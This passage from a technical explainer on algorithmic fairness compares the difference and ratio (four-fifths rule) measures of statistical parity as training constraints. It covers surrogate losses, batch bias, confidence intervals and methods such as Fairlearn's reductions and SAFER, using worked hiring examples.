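which is linear in the selection rates for any fixed limit t. A second inequality, p1 − t p0 ≥ 0, protects the reference group in the same way. In the hiring example, 0.15 − 0.8 × 0.20 = −0.01. The employer misses the four-fifths rule by one percentage point of the protected group's 1,000 applicants, which is the ten extra hires calculated earlier. The inequality involves no division, so it is still defined when the model selects nobody.

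A penalty on the ratio's shortfall is harder to train on because it has no fixed t, so the algorithm has to handle the whole curve instead of a single cut-off. The shortfall alone would be fairly easy to minimize, because the ratio of a mixture always lies between the ratios of its components, which makes the ratio better behaved than most non-convex functions. But adding the shortfall to a convex loss can produce a function with several separate local minima, which cannot happen with the absolute difference.

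Even for penalties, the advantage depends on how the model works. Selection rates are linear in the classifier but usually not in the model's parameters. In a logistic regression or a neural network, f(x) is a nonlinear function of the parameters, so the difference is non-convex in them too. The guarantee holds for methods that search over mixtures of classifiers, but not for ordinary neural network training. This may partly explain why penalties on the difference and the ratio gave nearly the same results in Yeh and colleagues' experiments with logistic models.

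### Parity as a guessing game

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, describe the same contrast in terms of errors. Imagine someone who sees only the model's decisions and tries to guess each person's group. They guess that everyone selected belongs to the reference group and everyone rejected belongs to the protected group. They are wrong about a share p0 of the protected group and a share 1 − p1 of the reference group. If mistakes about the protected group cost c and mistakes about the reference group cost 1 − c, the total is

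E(c) = c p0 + (1 − c)(1 − p1).

This is a cost-sensitive error, a standard quantity in machine learning that many existing algorithms can handle. Training usually minimizes this error, but here the aim is to keep it large, because decisions that reveal little about people's groups are close to parity.

With equal costs (c = 1/2), the error E(1/2) is (1 + p0 − p1)/2. The difference p0 − p1 is then 2E(1/2) − 1, so each can be computed from the other. In the hiring example, the error is (0.15 + 0.80)/2 = 0.475, which gives a difference of −0.05.

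The ratio has no such identity, but each limit on it corresponds to a limit on the error. Start with p0 ≥ t p1, add t(1 − p1) to both sides to get p0 + t(1 − p1) ≥ t, and divide by 1 + t. The result is

E(c) ≥ 1 − c, where c = 1/(1 + t).

For the four-fifths rule, c is 5/9 and the error must be at least 4/9, or 0.444. The employer's error at that cost is 0.439, so the model fails the rule. If the limit were 0.9 instead of 0.8, c would be 0.526 and the error would have to be at least 0.474. Changing the limit on the ratio changes both the cost and the minimum error, whereas the cost for the difference is always 1/2.

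The lemma for the difference seems to contain a misprint in the May 2017 preprint. Menon and Williamson subtract the protected group's rate from the reference group's, so their measure is M = p1 − p0 = 1 − 2E(1/2). They state that M ≥ τ is equivalent to E(1/2) ≥ 1 − c, with c = (1 + τ)/2. But M ≥ τ rearranges to E(1/2) ≤ (1 − τ)/2 = 1 − c. The equivalence holds if the first inequality is M ≤ τ, which also makes more sense because a tolerance is an upper limit on the difference. In the hiring example with τ = 0.1, the error of 0.475 is above 1 − c = 0.45 and M = 0.05 is below τ, as the corrected equivalence requires. The two-sided version needs the same correction.

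One two-sided version of the ratio rule limits both the ratio of selection rates, p0/p1, and the ratio of rejection rates, (1 − p0)/(1 − p1), and a model has to pass both tests. The second ratio comes from reversing every decision rather than swapping the groups, so this rule differs from one that divides the smaller selection rate by the larger.

One test of the ratio lemma used German credit records, split into people over 25 and everyone else. Across a range of models trained to predict a person's group, the error passed its cut-off exactly when the ratio passed 0.8. This checks the algebra but provides no evidence about training, since the two conditions are equivalent for any model.

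The fixed cost has a practical use. Menon and Williamson show that the most accurate classifier under these constraints needs two estimates for each person, the probability that they have a positive label and the probability that they belong to the reference group. It selects a person when

probability of a positive label > k + λ(probability of reference group − c̄),

where k is the ordinary threshold, λ sets how strongly fairness counts, and c̄ comes from the cost. For the difference, c̄ is simply the reference group's share of the population, or 0.5 if the groups are the same size. An analyst only has to adjust λ. For the ratio, Menon and Williamson say that c̄ needs tuning too, though without retraining either model. That is true if the analyst wants to explore many limits. If the limit is fixed at 0.8, the lemma gives the cost directly, and with groups of equal size c̄ is 0.556. So for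 someone who only has to meet the four-fifths rule, the difference saves almost no work.

They also prove that, for the difference, the lowest achievable error in predicting labels is a convex function of the tolerance. This helps when training with a penalty, because each tolerance then corresponds to some penalty weight. If the curve were concave in places, no penalty weight would reach those parts. They caution that the proof does not extend to the ratio.

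### Gradients at low selection rates

A penalty on the ratio is also harder to tune, especially when selection is rare. The derivative of the difference is always 1 with respect to p0 and −1 with respect to p1, while the corresponding derivatives of the ratio are 1/p1 and −p0/p1². The table compares these derivatives for two models that both have a ratio of 0.5, and also includes the logarithm of the ratio and the linear form of the four-fifths rule.

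| Quantity | Derivatives at p0 = 0.01, p1 = 0.02 | Derivatives at p0 = 0.40, p1 = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, p0 − p1 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Ratio, p0/p1 | 50 and −25 | 1.25 and −0.625 |
| Log-ratio, log p0 − log p1 | 100 and −50 | 2.5 and −1.25 |
| Linear form, p0 − 0.8 p1 | 1 and −0.8 | 1 and −0.8 |

The ratio's gradient is forty times as large at the lower rates. A penalty weight that works for a lender approving most applicants could make the fairness term outweigh the accuracy term in a hiring model that selects 2%. The balance can also shift during training, because selection rates often start far from their final values. Automatic gradient rescaling doesn't fix this, because it normally rescales the accuracy and fairness terms together.

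The larger numbers are partly useful, since a change of one percentage point matters more to people's relative chances when rates are low. The ratio also gives twice as much weight to raising the protected group's rate as to lowering the reference group's by the same amount, while the difference weights both changes equally. An analyst who wants to avoid levelling down, in which the better-off group loses favourable outcomes and nobody gains any, may prefer the ratio's weighting. The linear form keeps a milder version of this weighting, with weights of 1 and 0.8, and its gradient doesn't depend on the selection rates.

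### Small batches

Training algorithms usually estimate gradients from small random batches of data. A group's average in a random batch is an unbiased estimate of its average in the full data, meaning it is right on average over many batches. The same is true of the difference between two groups' averages. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) proves this for the gradient of a smoothed difference, provided that every batch contains the same number of people from each group. Fixing the numbers also ensures that no batch is missing a group.

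A ratio of two averages is biased, and in small batches it may be undefined. Suppose each batch contains eight people from each group, and the model selects 5% of both groups overall. In about 66% of batches (0.95 to the eighth power), it selects nobody from the reference group, so the ratio is undefined. Discarding those batches creates a severe bias. In each remaining batch, the model selects at least one person from the reference group, so that group's rate is at least 12.5%, while the protected group's rate still averages 5%. The average ratio over these batches is about 0.36, although the true ratio is one.

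The ratio's bias shrinks quickly as the number of selected people grows. With 100 people from each group and selection rates of 20%, the average ratio is only about 4% too high. Smoothing, which replaces yes-or-no decisions with probabilities, also helps because the average probability in a batch is rarely exactly zero. The ratio is then defined in nearly every batch and varies less, though it is still biased.

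The difference loses some of its advantage when used as a penalty, because penalties generally use its absolute value or its square, and batch estimates of both are biased. In the example with eight people from each group and equal selection rates of 5%, the absolute difference within a batch averages 0.07, which is larger than the selection rates. The penalty would therefore push the model to correct random variation between batches. For the square, one remedy is to multiply an estimate of the difference from one batch by an estimate of its gradient from a separate batch.

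The linear form p0 − t p1 is a weighted difference of averages, so its estimate is unbiased under the same conditions as the estimate of the difference. Small batches are therefore a good reason to avoid computing a ratio in each batch, but a limit on the ratio can still be used in its linear form.

### Confidence intervals for the ratio

Estimates of the ratio can be imprecise even on a full data set. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, call the estimate unstable and criticize most papers for reporting the ratio without indicating how reliable it is. They derived a formula for a 95% confidence interval and applied it to the recorded labels in three widely used data sets.

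| Data set and comparison | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income), gender | 0.36 | 0.34 to 0.38 |
| Adult (high income), ethnic origin | 0.60 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| German Credit (loan granted), origin | 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), ethnic origin | 0.76 | 0.72 to 0.81 |

The Adult data covers about 48,000 people, and both of its ratios are clearly below 0.8. The other two intervals include 0.8, so a ratio of 0.77 in the German data doesn't establish that the bank's decisions fall below the four-fifths threshold. To check the formula, Besse and colleagues also resampled the Adult data 1,000 times and got an almost identical interval for gender.

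The precision of the ratio depends mainly on how many people the model selects. If it selects k0 people from the protected group and k1 from the reference group, the standard error as a share of the ratio is roughly

√((1 − p0)/k0 + (1 − p1)/k1).

In the hiring example, with 150 and 200 people selected, the standard error of the ratio is about 10% of its value, and the 95% interval for the ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.61 to 0.89. With the same selection rates but only 100 applicants in each group, the interval would run from about 0.29 to 1.21.

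Switching to the difference would not settle whether the employer meets the four-fifths rule. The interval for the difference runs from −0.083 to −0.017. It excludes zero, just as the ratio's interval excludes one, but it includes −0.04, the largest gap that the rule allows at a reference rate of 20%. With either measure, the uncertainty comes from the limited number of hires.

### Raising both selection rates

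A ratio penalty can also reward a change that leaves the gap in selection rates unchanged. Suppose a model selects 10% of the protected group and 20% of the reference group, and training lowers the threshold until it selects 60% and 70%. The ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.86, but the gap is still ten percentage points. If the penalty has a large enough weight, selecting more people from both groups may be an easier way to reduce the penalty than finding better candidates in the protected group.

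A model can reduce the difference by selecting fewer people, because multiplying both groups' selection rates by the same factor below one shrinks the difference without changing the ratio. The ratio has the opposite weakness, because adding the same amount to both rates moves a ratio below one closer to one without changing the difference.

Rewriting the ratio rule as a linear constraint removes the problems with gradients and batches, but not this one. With a limit of 0.8, a model with selection rates of 10% and 20% fails (0.10 − 0.8 × 0.20 = −0.06), while one with rates of 60% and 70% passes (0.60 − 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.04), even though the gap is 10 percentage points in both cases.

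How much this matters depends on the application. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies can require the overall selection rate to stay constant, which prevents both groups' rates from rising or falling together. A lender or university that can expand has more freedom, and a higher approval rate may be good for applicants, but it is bad if the extra borrowers can't repay their loans. Anyone who trains on either measure without fixing the overall rate should report both groups' selection rates so that readers can see how the model improved.

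### Methods that keep the ratio

Several methods set a limit on the ratio during training instead of replacing it with the difference. Khatti and colleagues used the two linear inequalities directly, with a smooth approximation of the yes-or-no decision. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers on the Adult data, comparing men and women, and a simpler model on law-school records, comparing racial groups. With the limit set at 0.8, both models met it on the training data, with accuracies of 81.4% and 90.1%. The constraint began to affect the Adult model at a limit between 0.3 and 0.4, so setting it at 0.8 at least doubled the ratio. Results on separate test data were similar.

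They also compared hard constraints with penalties and found the constraints much easier to control. Each constrained model came close to the requested ratio. With penalties, they had to search for a suitable weight, and on the law-school data a heavier penalty did not always make the model fairer. However, the penalty used the squared difference and the constraint limited the ratio, so the comparison changed both the method and the measure. It is good evidence that a neural network can be trained with a ratio limit, but weaker evidence about which measure works better.

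The *Mitigation* chapter of Fairlearn's user guide describes a method that works with almost any existing learning algorithm. It comes from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues. The method gives each fairness constraint a weight and uses these weights to relabel and reweight the training examples. An ordinary algorithm then trains a classifier on the altered data. If the classifier violates a constraint, the method increases that constraint's weight and trains again. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from different rounds, and selection rates are linear for such mixtures.

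Fairlearn still lets the user set a bound on either the difference or the ratio, according to its current documentation. With a ratio bound r, each group's selection rate divided by the overall rate must lie between r and 1/r. The software rewrites this as two linear inequalities for each group. In the documentation's example, the model selects 60% of group a, 20% of group b and 40% of everyone. With r = 0.9, each group's rate would have to be between 36% and 44.4%, so group a's is too high and group b's is too low.

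This bound is looser than the four-fifths rule because it compares each group with the overall rate. If r is 0.8 and the overall rate is 40%, one group's rate can be as low as 32% and another's as high as 50%. The ratio between those groups is then 0.64, which is r squared. Setting r to the square root of 0.8, or about 0.894, guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8 between groups. Similarly, the gap between two groups can be up to twice the difference bound that the user enters.

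L. Elisa Celis and colleagues took a more general approach in *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2019). Their meta-algorithm can limit the ratio of the lowest group value to the highest for many measures. It fixes a lower bound for every group, and the required ratio then determines an upper bound. For example, if the lower bound is 20% and the limit is 0.8, no group can be above 25%. The algorithm solves the problem for a range of lower bounds and keeps the most accurate solution. This search is useful for measures such as predictive value (the share of selected people whose true label is positive), because the denominator changes with the model. It isn't necessary for selection rates, because p0 − t p1 is already linear.

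A penalty can also use the log-ratio, which penalizes ratios of 0.5 and 2 equally. But this makes the large gradients at low rates even larger, and the log-ratio is undefined if either rate is zero. Adding a small constant to both rates reduces these problems but distorts the ratio. With a constant of 0.01, the derivatives at rates of 1% and 2% fall from 100 and −50 to 50 and −33, but the ratio used in the penalty rises from 0.50 to 0.67. For a hard constraint, the logarithm makes no difference when both rates are positive, because requiring the absolute log-ratio to be at most log(1/t) is equivalent to the two linear inequalities.

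## Turning the difference into a loss

A selection rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold, so its gradient is almost always zero. A gradient-based algorithm therefore can't train directly on the difference in selection rates. Training methods instead replace the yes-or-no decision with a surrogate, a function that changes gradually with the score.

Let t be a person's score minus the threshold. The model selects people with t above zero, so the decision is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0. With a surrogate φ(t) in place of the step, the difference becomes

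D_φ = (average φ(t) in the protected group) − (average φ(t) in the reference group).

The table lists the main choices for this surrogate difference.

| Surrogate | φ(t) | Convex | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | t | Yes | Unlimited |
| Hinge | max(t + 1, 0) | Yes | 0 upwards |
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^t) | Yes | Above 0 |
| Raw probability | The model's estimated probability | No | 0 to 1 |
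| Scaled sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−wt)) | No | 0 to 1 |
| Smoothed step | A ramp from 0 to 1 with rounded corners | No | About 0 to 1 |

No useful surrogate is both convex and bounded, because a convex function that rises anywhere keeps rising without limit. Convex surrogates make training easier, but their values can be far from the decision they replace. Using a bounded surrogate keeps the values closer to that decision but removes the guarantee that training will find the best model.

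### The linear surrogate

Zafar and colleagues, who avoided the ratio because it is non-convex and has flat regions, used the simplest surrogate, t itself. They limited the covariance between group membership and t:

C = (1/N) Σ (Aᵢ − Ā) tᵢ,

where A is 1 for the reference group and 0 for the protected group. If the groups have N1 and N0 members, the average of A is N1/N. Each reference member's t then has a weight of N0/N, and each protected member's has a weight of −N1/N. Writing m1 and m0 for the two groups' average t, the sum is N1(N0/N)m1 − N0(N1/N)m0. Dividing by N gives

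C = (N0 N1/N²)(m1 − m0).

The covariance is therefore the linear surrogate difference times N0N1/N², with the groups subtracted in the opposite order. This factor is 1/4 for groups of equal size and shrinks as the group sizes become more unequal. It is 0.219 and 0.046 in the two data sets that Zafar and colleagues used, so the same covariance limit allows a gap in average t that is almost five times as large on the second as on the first.

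In a linear model, t is a linear function of the parameters, so the covariance limit keeps the training problem convex. The model needs data on people's groups only during training, not when it makes decisions. This matters for hiring, because US law forbids separate cut-offs by race or sex.

Zafar and colleagues trained logistic regressions and support vector machines on two data sets, Adult and Bank, using five random splits of each. Adult has 45,222 people, and the task is to predict who earns over $50,000, with women and men as the groups. Bank has 41,188 clients, and the task is to predict who will open a term deposit. The protected group in Bank was clients aged 25 to 60, of whom 10% opened one, compared with 34% of younger and older clients. As Zafar and colleagues tightened the covariance limit, the ratio on the training data rose, and it reached one at zero covariance. An older method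 that resamples the training data never reached a ratio of 0.8. A penalized logistic regression was about as accurate as their models, but it used each person's group when making decisions. The trade-offs between accuracy and fairness looked much the same when they measured fairness by the difference instead of the ratio.

On Adult, the constrained models selected more women and fewer men. On Bank, they approached parity only by levelling down, rejecting younger and older clients whom the unconstrained model had selected. Zafar and colleagues therefore reversed the problem, minimizing the covariance subject to a limit on the loss. They also required that reference-group members already selected stay selected. These models selected more people from both groups, but were less accurate at the same ratio.

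### Gaps between the surrogate and the decisions

Zafar and colleagues acknowledged that they had only observed the link between covariance and the ratio, and had no formula for it. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls D − D_φ the surrogate-fairness gap. Training reduces D_φ but does not directly reduce the gap.

The linear surrogate can be far from the true difference, because a group's average score doesn't determine how many of its members are above the threshold. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives one data set where the surrogate difference is 0 but the true difference is 0.25, and another where the surrogate is 0.5 but the true difference is 0. A limit on the surrogate can therefore allow an unfair model or rule out a fair one.

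The first problem can occur with only four people in each group. Suppose t is −1, −1, −1 and 3 in the protected group, and −1, −1, 1 and 1 in the reference group. Both averages are zero, but the model selects one person from the protected group and two from the reference group. In the protected group's average, the single score of 3 cancels out the three rejected people's scores of −1.

Such scores are fairly common. Yao and colleagues plotted people's distances from the decision boundary for logistic regressions on three data sets, and counted 7.61% of people in Adult, 5.12% in COMPAS and 0.82% in Bank as unusually far away. The models selected nearly all of them. Moving these people further from the boundary would change the surrogate difference without changing any decisions.

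A single outlier can sharply reduce the accuracy of a model trained with a linear penalty. Bendekgey and Sudderth, in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, trained a logistic regression on synthetic data, where the unconstrained model had an accuracy of 0.89 and a difference of 0.33. A linear penalty strong enough to cut the difference to 0.03 lowered accuracy to 0.74. They then added one person with feature values of 1,000, when everyone else's were below about 15. The unconstrained model already classified this person correctly and didn't change, but the accuracy of the penalized model fell to 0.53 at the same difference. A model trained with their own surrogate, the log-sigmoid sum, kept its accuracy of 0.74.

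They also found that an unbounded surrogate can make the training problem break down completely. Their penalty is λD_φ, without an absolute value, and with the favoured group's average first. Training can push it below zero, which may be necessary to bring the true difference within the tolerance. Suppose one of the features is whether a person works in a particular job, and the job is more common in the favoured group. Lowering the weight on that feature reduces the favoured group's average score more than the other group's, so the penalty falls. The prediction loss rises because some people in the job have positive labels. If the weight is already very low, both changes are proportional to any further decrease, and the penalty falls faster than the loss rises when

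λ > (share of everyone who has the job and a positive label) / (gap between the groups' shares in the job).

Above this critical value, the algorithm can keep improving its objective without limit by lowering the same weight. On Adult, the critical value is about 0.066, set by the feature for protective-service jobs such as policing. Only 4% of people have such a job, so the damage barely affects overall accuracy. Neural networks are more vulnerable because they can learn new features that lower the critical value.

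An absolute or squared penalty can't fall below zero, which prevents this runaway. But it has no further effect once the surrogate difference is zero, when the true difference may still be large, as in the four-person example. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020), by Michael Lohaus and colleagues, instead proposes searching for a penalty weight that brings the true difference to zero. The search needs one weight that leaves the first group ahead and another that puts the second group ahead. Bendekgey and Sudderth show that the second weight may not exist if the surrogate is unbounded.

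### Hinges and convex–concave pairs

A hinge, max(t + 1, 0), is zero for everyone well below the threshold but still grows without limit above it, where Yao and colleagues found most of the extreme scores. The hinge also loses the linear surrogate's main advantage, convexity, because the surrogate difference subtracts one group's average from the other's, and subtracting a convex function generally gives a non-convex result.

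Zhang and colleagues avoid the subtraction by counting rejections in one group. Since p1 − p0 = p1 + (1 − p0) − 1, they can replace both steps with the same convex function κ and require

(average κ(t) in the reference group) + (average κ(−t) in the protected group) − 1 ≤ limit.

They use a concave function for the opposite direction. Both constraints are then convex for a linear model, so an algorithm can find the best model that meets them.

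The constraints are still inaccurate. With the hinge as κ, the left-hand side is at least 1 whenever the two groups have identical scores, because κ(t) + κ(−t) is never below 2. Dividing every score in the four-person example by three changes no decisions, so the true difference is still 0.25 in size, but the left-hand side is then exactly 1. Any limit that allows a model with identical scores in both groups therefore also allows this unfair one. Zhang and colleagues derive limits that guarantee a chosen tolerance, but with a hinge, a limit strict enough to rule out the unfair model also rules out every model that scores the groups identically.

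Their paper also gives a test of whether training needs a fairness term. A classifier reaches the largest possible difference by selecting exactly the people whose features make them more likely than average to belong to the reference group. If that difference is within the tolerance, then so is the difference for every other classifier using those features. In their example, 51% of men and 48% of women have high grades, so no admissions rule based on grades alone can have a difference larger than 0.03.

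### Raw probabilities and sigmoids

Many penalties average the model's estimated probabilities in each group. These lie between 0 and 1, so no single person can dominate the average. The averages would equal the groups' expected selection rates if the model selected people at random with those probabilities, but most models select everyone above a threshold such as 0.5.

Suppose a model gives everyone in the protected group a probability of 0.49 and everyone in the reference group 0.51. The group averages are almost equal, but the model rejects the whole protected group and selects the whole reference group. In a second case, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.95, so the model selects everyone. The table compares the surrogates in both cases, using log-odds as the score for the linear surrogate.

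| Measure | Probabilities 0.49 and 0.51 | Probabilities 0.60 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | −1 | 0 |
| Linear surrogate | −0.08 | −2.54 |
| Raw probability | −0.02 | −0.35 |
| Sigmoid of (probability − 0.5)/0.05 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Sigmoid of (probability − 0.5)/0.005 | −0.76 | 0.00 |

The linear surrogate and the raw probabilities both rank the two cases in the wrong order. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that the raw difference can be off from the true difference by almost 1, and that no constant multiplier fixes this. The first case would need a multiplier of 50, which would turn the second case's −0.35 into −17.5.

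The last two rows use steeper sigmoids. In a logistic regression, the raw probability is a sigmoid of the score with w = 1. Yao and colleagues propose raising w. They compared this scaled sigmoid with linear, hinge, log-sigmoid and ordinary sigmoid surrogates in logistic regressions on Adult, Bank and COMPAS. The scaled sigmoid gave smaller true differences than the three unbounded surrogates at similar accuracy, and its results varied less between runs.

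The drawback of a steep sigmoid is that its gradient is close to zero for everyone far from the threshold. This is partly desirable, since only people near the threshold are likely to get a different decision after a small change. But if w is very large and few people are near the threshold, there is almost no gradient to train on.

Yao and colleagues also tried correcting the gap directly. Their method multiplies one group's surrogate by a factor, which it recalculates between rounds of training so that the surrogate difference matches the true one. This made models with unbounded surrogates fairer, but sometimes made those with sigmoid surrogates slightly less fair.

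### The smoothed step

The surrogate that Khatti and colleagues used for their neural network starts as a ramp, min(max(t + 0.5, 0), 1). The ramp has two sharp corners. To round them, they replace each max(u, 0) with ½(u + √(u² + μ)), where μ is a small positive number. This gives

φ(t) = 1 − ½(1 − v + √((1 − v)² + μ)), where v = ½(t + ½ + √((t + ½)² + μ)).

The lowest value is slightly below zero, by about μ/4. To make the ramp steeper, they multiply t by a constant before applying φ.

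Steepness mattered more than the choice of function. Without the multiplier, models trained with the smoothed step almost reached the requested ratio, while those trained with a sigmoid fell far short. With a multiplier of 50, models trained with either function came very close.

The sigmoid probably fails because these models output probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, t lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so an ordinary sigmoid only ranges from 0.38 to 0.62. In the Adult training data, 30.9% of men and 11.2% of women have high incomes, a ratio of 0.36. A model that predicted these labels with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 would have a surrogate ratio of 0.89 and pass a limit of 0.8. The unscaled ramp avoids this because it equals the raw probability over the same range.

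Khatti and colleagues also give a bound on the true difference. Suppose φ(t) is within γ of 1 for everyone selected and within γ of 0 for everyone rejected. They state that if |D_φ| ≤ ε, then |D| ≤ ε + γ. This is not quite right. Each group's average can differ from its selection rate by up to γ, and the two errors can add up, so the direct bound is

|D| ≤ ε + 2γ.

For example, let γ be 0.1, and let φ be 0.9 for everyone in the reference group and 0.1 for everyone in the protected group. The surrogate difference is 0.8 in size and the true difference is 1, which exceeds the stated bound of 0.9 but equals the corrected one. The error is in a step of the proof that places 2φ − 1 within γ of 1, when it can be 2γ away.

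The error matters little when the difference is small, because the two groups can't then both have the worst errors. A closer calculation gives |D| ≤ (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 0.061 for ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, compared with 0.060 from the stated bound. Yao and colleagues, whose theorem Khatti and colleagues adapted, give a bound of ε/2 + γ. That bound can't hold for a sigmoid, because the surrogate and true differences become equal as γ approaches zero. It would be correct for a surrogate that ranges from −1 to 1.

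Small errors in the surrogate can still affect whether a model passes the four-fifths rule in training. In the hiring example, the selection rates are 15% and 20%. If γ is 0.01, the surrogate averages could be as high as 0.1585 for the protected group and as low as 0.198 for the reference group. Their ratio is just over 0.8, so the model would meet the constraint in training although its true ratio is 0.75. Developers should check the actual decisions after training, whichever surrogate they use.

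Adult is the better test of the two data sets in these experiments. Its labels' ratio is far below the limit of 0.8, and the constrained model's accuracy of 81.4% is well above the 75.6% from predicting that nobody has a high income. In the law-school data, the labels already had a ratio of 0.78, so the limit required little change. The constrained model's accuracy there was 90.1%, only one percentage point above the 89.1% from giving everyone a positive prediction.

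### Penalties and hard constraints

For convex problems, a penalty and a hard constraint can lead to the same model. Bendekgey and Sudderth note that even without convexity, a local minimum of the penalized loss is normally also a local solution of the constrained problem, if the limit is set to the surrogate difference at that minimum. In practice, a hard constraint is easier to set because the developer specifies the tolerance directly instead of tuning a weight.

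Once a model is within the tolerance, a hard constraint has no effect, but a penalty keeps pushing towards parity and may lower accuracy to reduce the difference further than the tolerance requires. A squared penalty pushes less as the difference shrinks, while an absolute penalty pushes equally hard until the difference reaches zero.

Hard constraints need a more specialized algorithm. Khatti and colleagues used sequential quadratic programming, which approximates the loss by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones, solves that simpler problem, takes a step and repeats. They argue that this takes less time overall because it avoids tuning a weight. Training time also depended on the surrogate. A training run on Adult averaged 380 minutes on a laptop with the smoothed step, 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with the covariance. These averages combine penalty and constraint runs,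 so they don't isolate the effect of the constraints.

A hard constraint can also force a model to give up most of its predictive value. When Khatti and colleagues combined the ratio limit on Adult with a second fairness constraint, which they call equal impact, accuracy fell to 75.7%, almost exactly what a model would achieve by predicting that nobody has a high income. A penalty would have let the developer accept a less fair but more useful model. That freedom is worth less to a developer who has to meet a fixed legal or company limit, and a hard constraint with a steep surrogate is then the more direct tool.

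### Training with many small groups

Both approaches treat the difference in the training data as real, even when it could easily be due to chance. This becomes a serious problem when a developer compares groups defined by combinations of characteristics, such as race, sex and age. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* includes a test on the Adult dataset with 4,522 training examples and 228 overlapping groups, averaging about 20 members each. Its method, SAFER (Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer), is designed to penalize only the part of a difference that chance can't explain.

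SAFER compares each group with everyone else. It first smooths the decisions with a sigmoid of (f − 0.5)/τ, where f is the model's probability and τ, set to 0.05, controls the steepness. The paper proves that the smoothed difference is within

4Lτ log 2 + 2e^(−δ/τ)

of the true one, where L is the highest density of scores within δ of the threshold. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1 and the bound is about 0.14. That is a weak guarantee for anyone who needs a tolerance of 0.05, although the actual error will often be smaller because errors on either side of the threshold partly cancel. Reducing τ to 0.005 cuts the bound to 0.014 but leaves fewer people with a useful gradient.

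The next step is a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better two separate selection rates fit the smoothed decisions than one shared rate. SAFER uses the result to estimate the standard error of the gap. The penalty for each group is then a smooth version of

max(0, |gap| − 1.96 × standard error).

With 1,000 people in each group, the hiring example has a gap of 0.05 and a standard error of about 0.017. The allowance for chance is 0.033, so the penalty applies to the remaining 0.017. With 100 people in each group, the allowance would be 0.105, which is more than the gap, so the penalty would almost vanish. SAFER treats the standard error as fixed within each update, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the estimate noisier. A second, much weaker penalty applies to every group and keeps training from stalling when a gap gets close to its allowance.

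The main benchmark measures gaps in true positive rates rather than selection rates. For each method, the table gives the lowest log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, among settings that at least halved the average gap beyond chance. The comparison method is an ordinary penalty on squared gaps in raw probabilities.

| Data set | SAFER | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 |
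| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan credit default | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| US public health insurance | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER did best on all five data sets, but by a clear margin only on Adult. The squared penalty lacks both SAFER's smoothing and its allowance for chance, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Experiments that removed one part at a time suggest that smoothing accounted for much of the improvement. On Adult, a version using raw probabilities had a log loss of 0.57 at a very low level of unfairness, while the full method had 0.43.

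The allowance for chance mattered most on German Credit, where a model trained on 500 people showed almost no gaps that chance couldn't explain. Without the allowance, log loss rose from 0.53 to 0.69 as the penalty weight increased, which is about the loss from giving everyone a probability of 50%. With the allowance, log loss stayed near 0.53 at the same weights. Removing the allowance made no difference on COMPAS, and on Adult it did harm only at higher weights.

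The results for statistical parity are less detailed. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, SAFER had a lower log loss than the raw-probability penalty at the same level of unfairness, with the largest advantage on Adult. The paper attributes the advantage mainly to smoothing. Selection rates use everyone in a group, while true positive rates use only people with positive labels, so more of the gaps in selection rate were already too large to be due to chance.

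Because SAFER is cautious, it often fails to detect that a model treats a small group worse. In a simulation with a true gap of 15 percentage points, the test detected the gap in about 9% of cases when a group had around five people with positive labels, and in about 95% when it had around 120. A group whose gap goes undetected gets almost no correction. The paper recommends treating such cases as unresolved and collecting more data or examining how the model makes its decisions.

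SAFER uses the same training objective for both the difference and the ratio. This objective tests for exact parity, so it does not fit the four-fifths rule. Selection rates of 19% and 20% have a ratio of 0.95, which easily passes the rule, but SAFER would start to penalize the gap with more than about 12,000 people in each group. To fit the rule, the objective would have to test whether p0 − 0.8 p1 is below zero instead.

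## What parity costs in accuracy

Bringing groups' selection rates closer together usually makes a model less accurate on its recorded labels. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, call the extra error the "price for fairness", defined as the lowest error possible under a fairness condition minus the lowest error possible without one. Its size depends mostly on how much the groups' base rates differ and how well the features predict the labels, but also on whether the developer limits the difference or the ratio.

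### The most accurate classifier under each limit

Let q be the probability that a person has a positive label, given their features and group. Selecting this person is correct with probability q and rejecting them with probability 1 − q, so selecting rather than rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2q − 1. With no fairness constraint, the most accurate classifier selects everyone with q above 1/2.

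Under a limit on either measure, the most accurate classifier still applies a threshold to q, but a different one for each group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley give a short proof in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017). For any pair of selection rates, the model makes the most correct decisions by selecting the people with the highest q in each group, so the limit only affects which pair of rates is best.

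The thresholds themselves come from comparing costs. Suppose the unconstrained classifier leaves the reference group too far ahead. The developer can select some protected-group members with q just below 1/2, or reject some reference-group members with q just above it. Let s0 and s1 be the two groups' shares of the population. One changed decision moves a small group's selection rate further than a large group's. The accuracy lost for each point of movement is therefore proportional to s0(1 − 2q) in the protected group and s1(2q − 1) in the reference group. These costs must be equal at the best pair of thresholds, because otherwise the developer could replace expensive changes in one group with cheap changes in the other. If λ is their common value, the thresholds are

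protected group: 1/2 − λ/(2s0)

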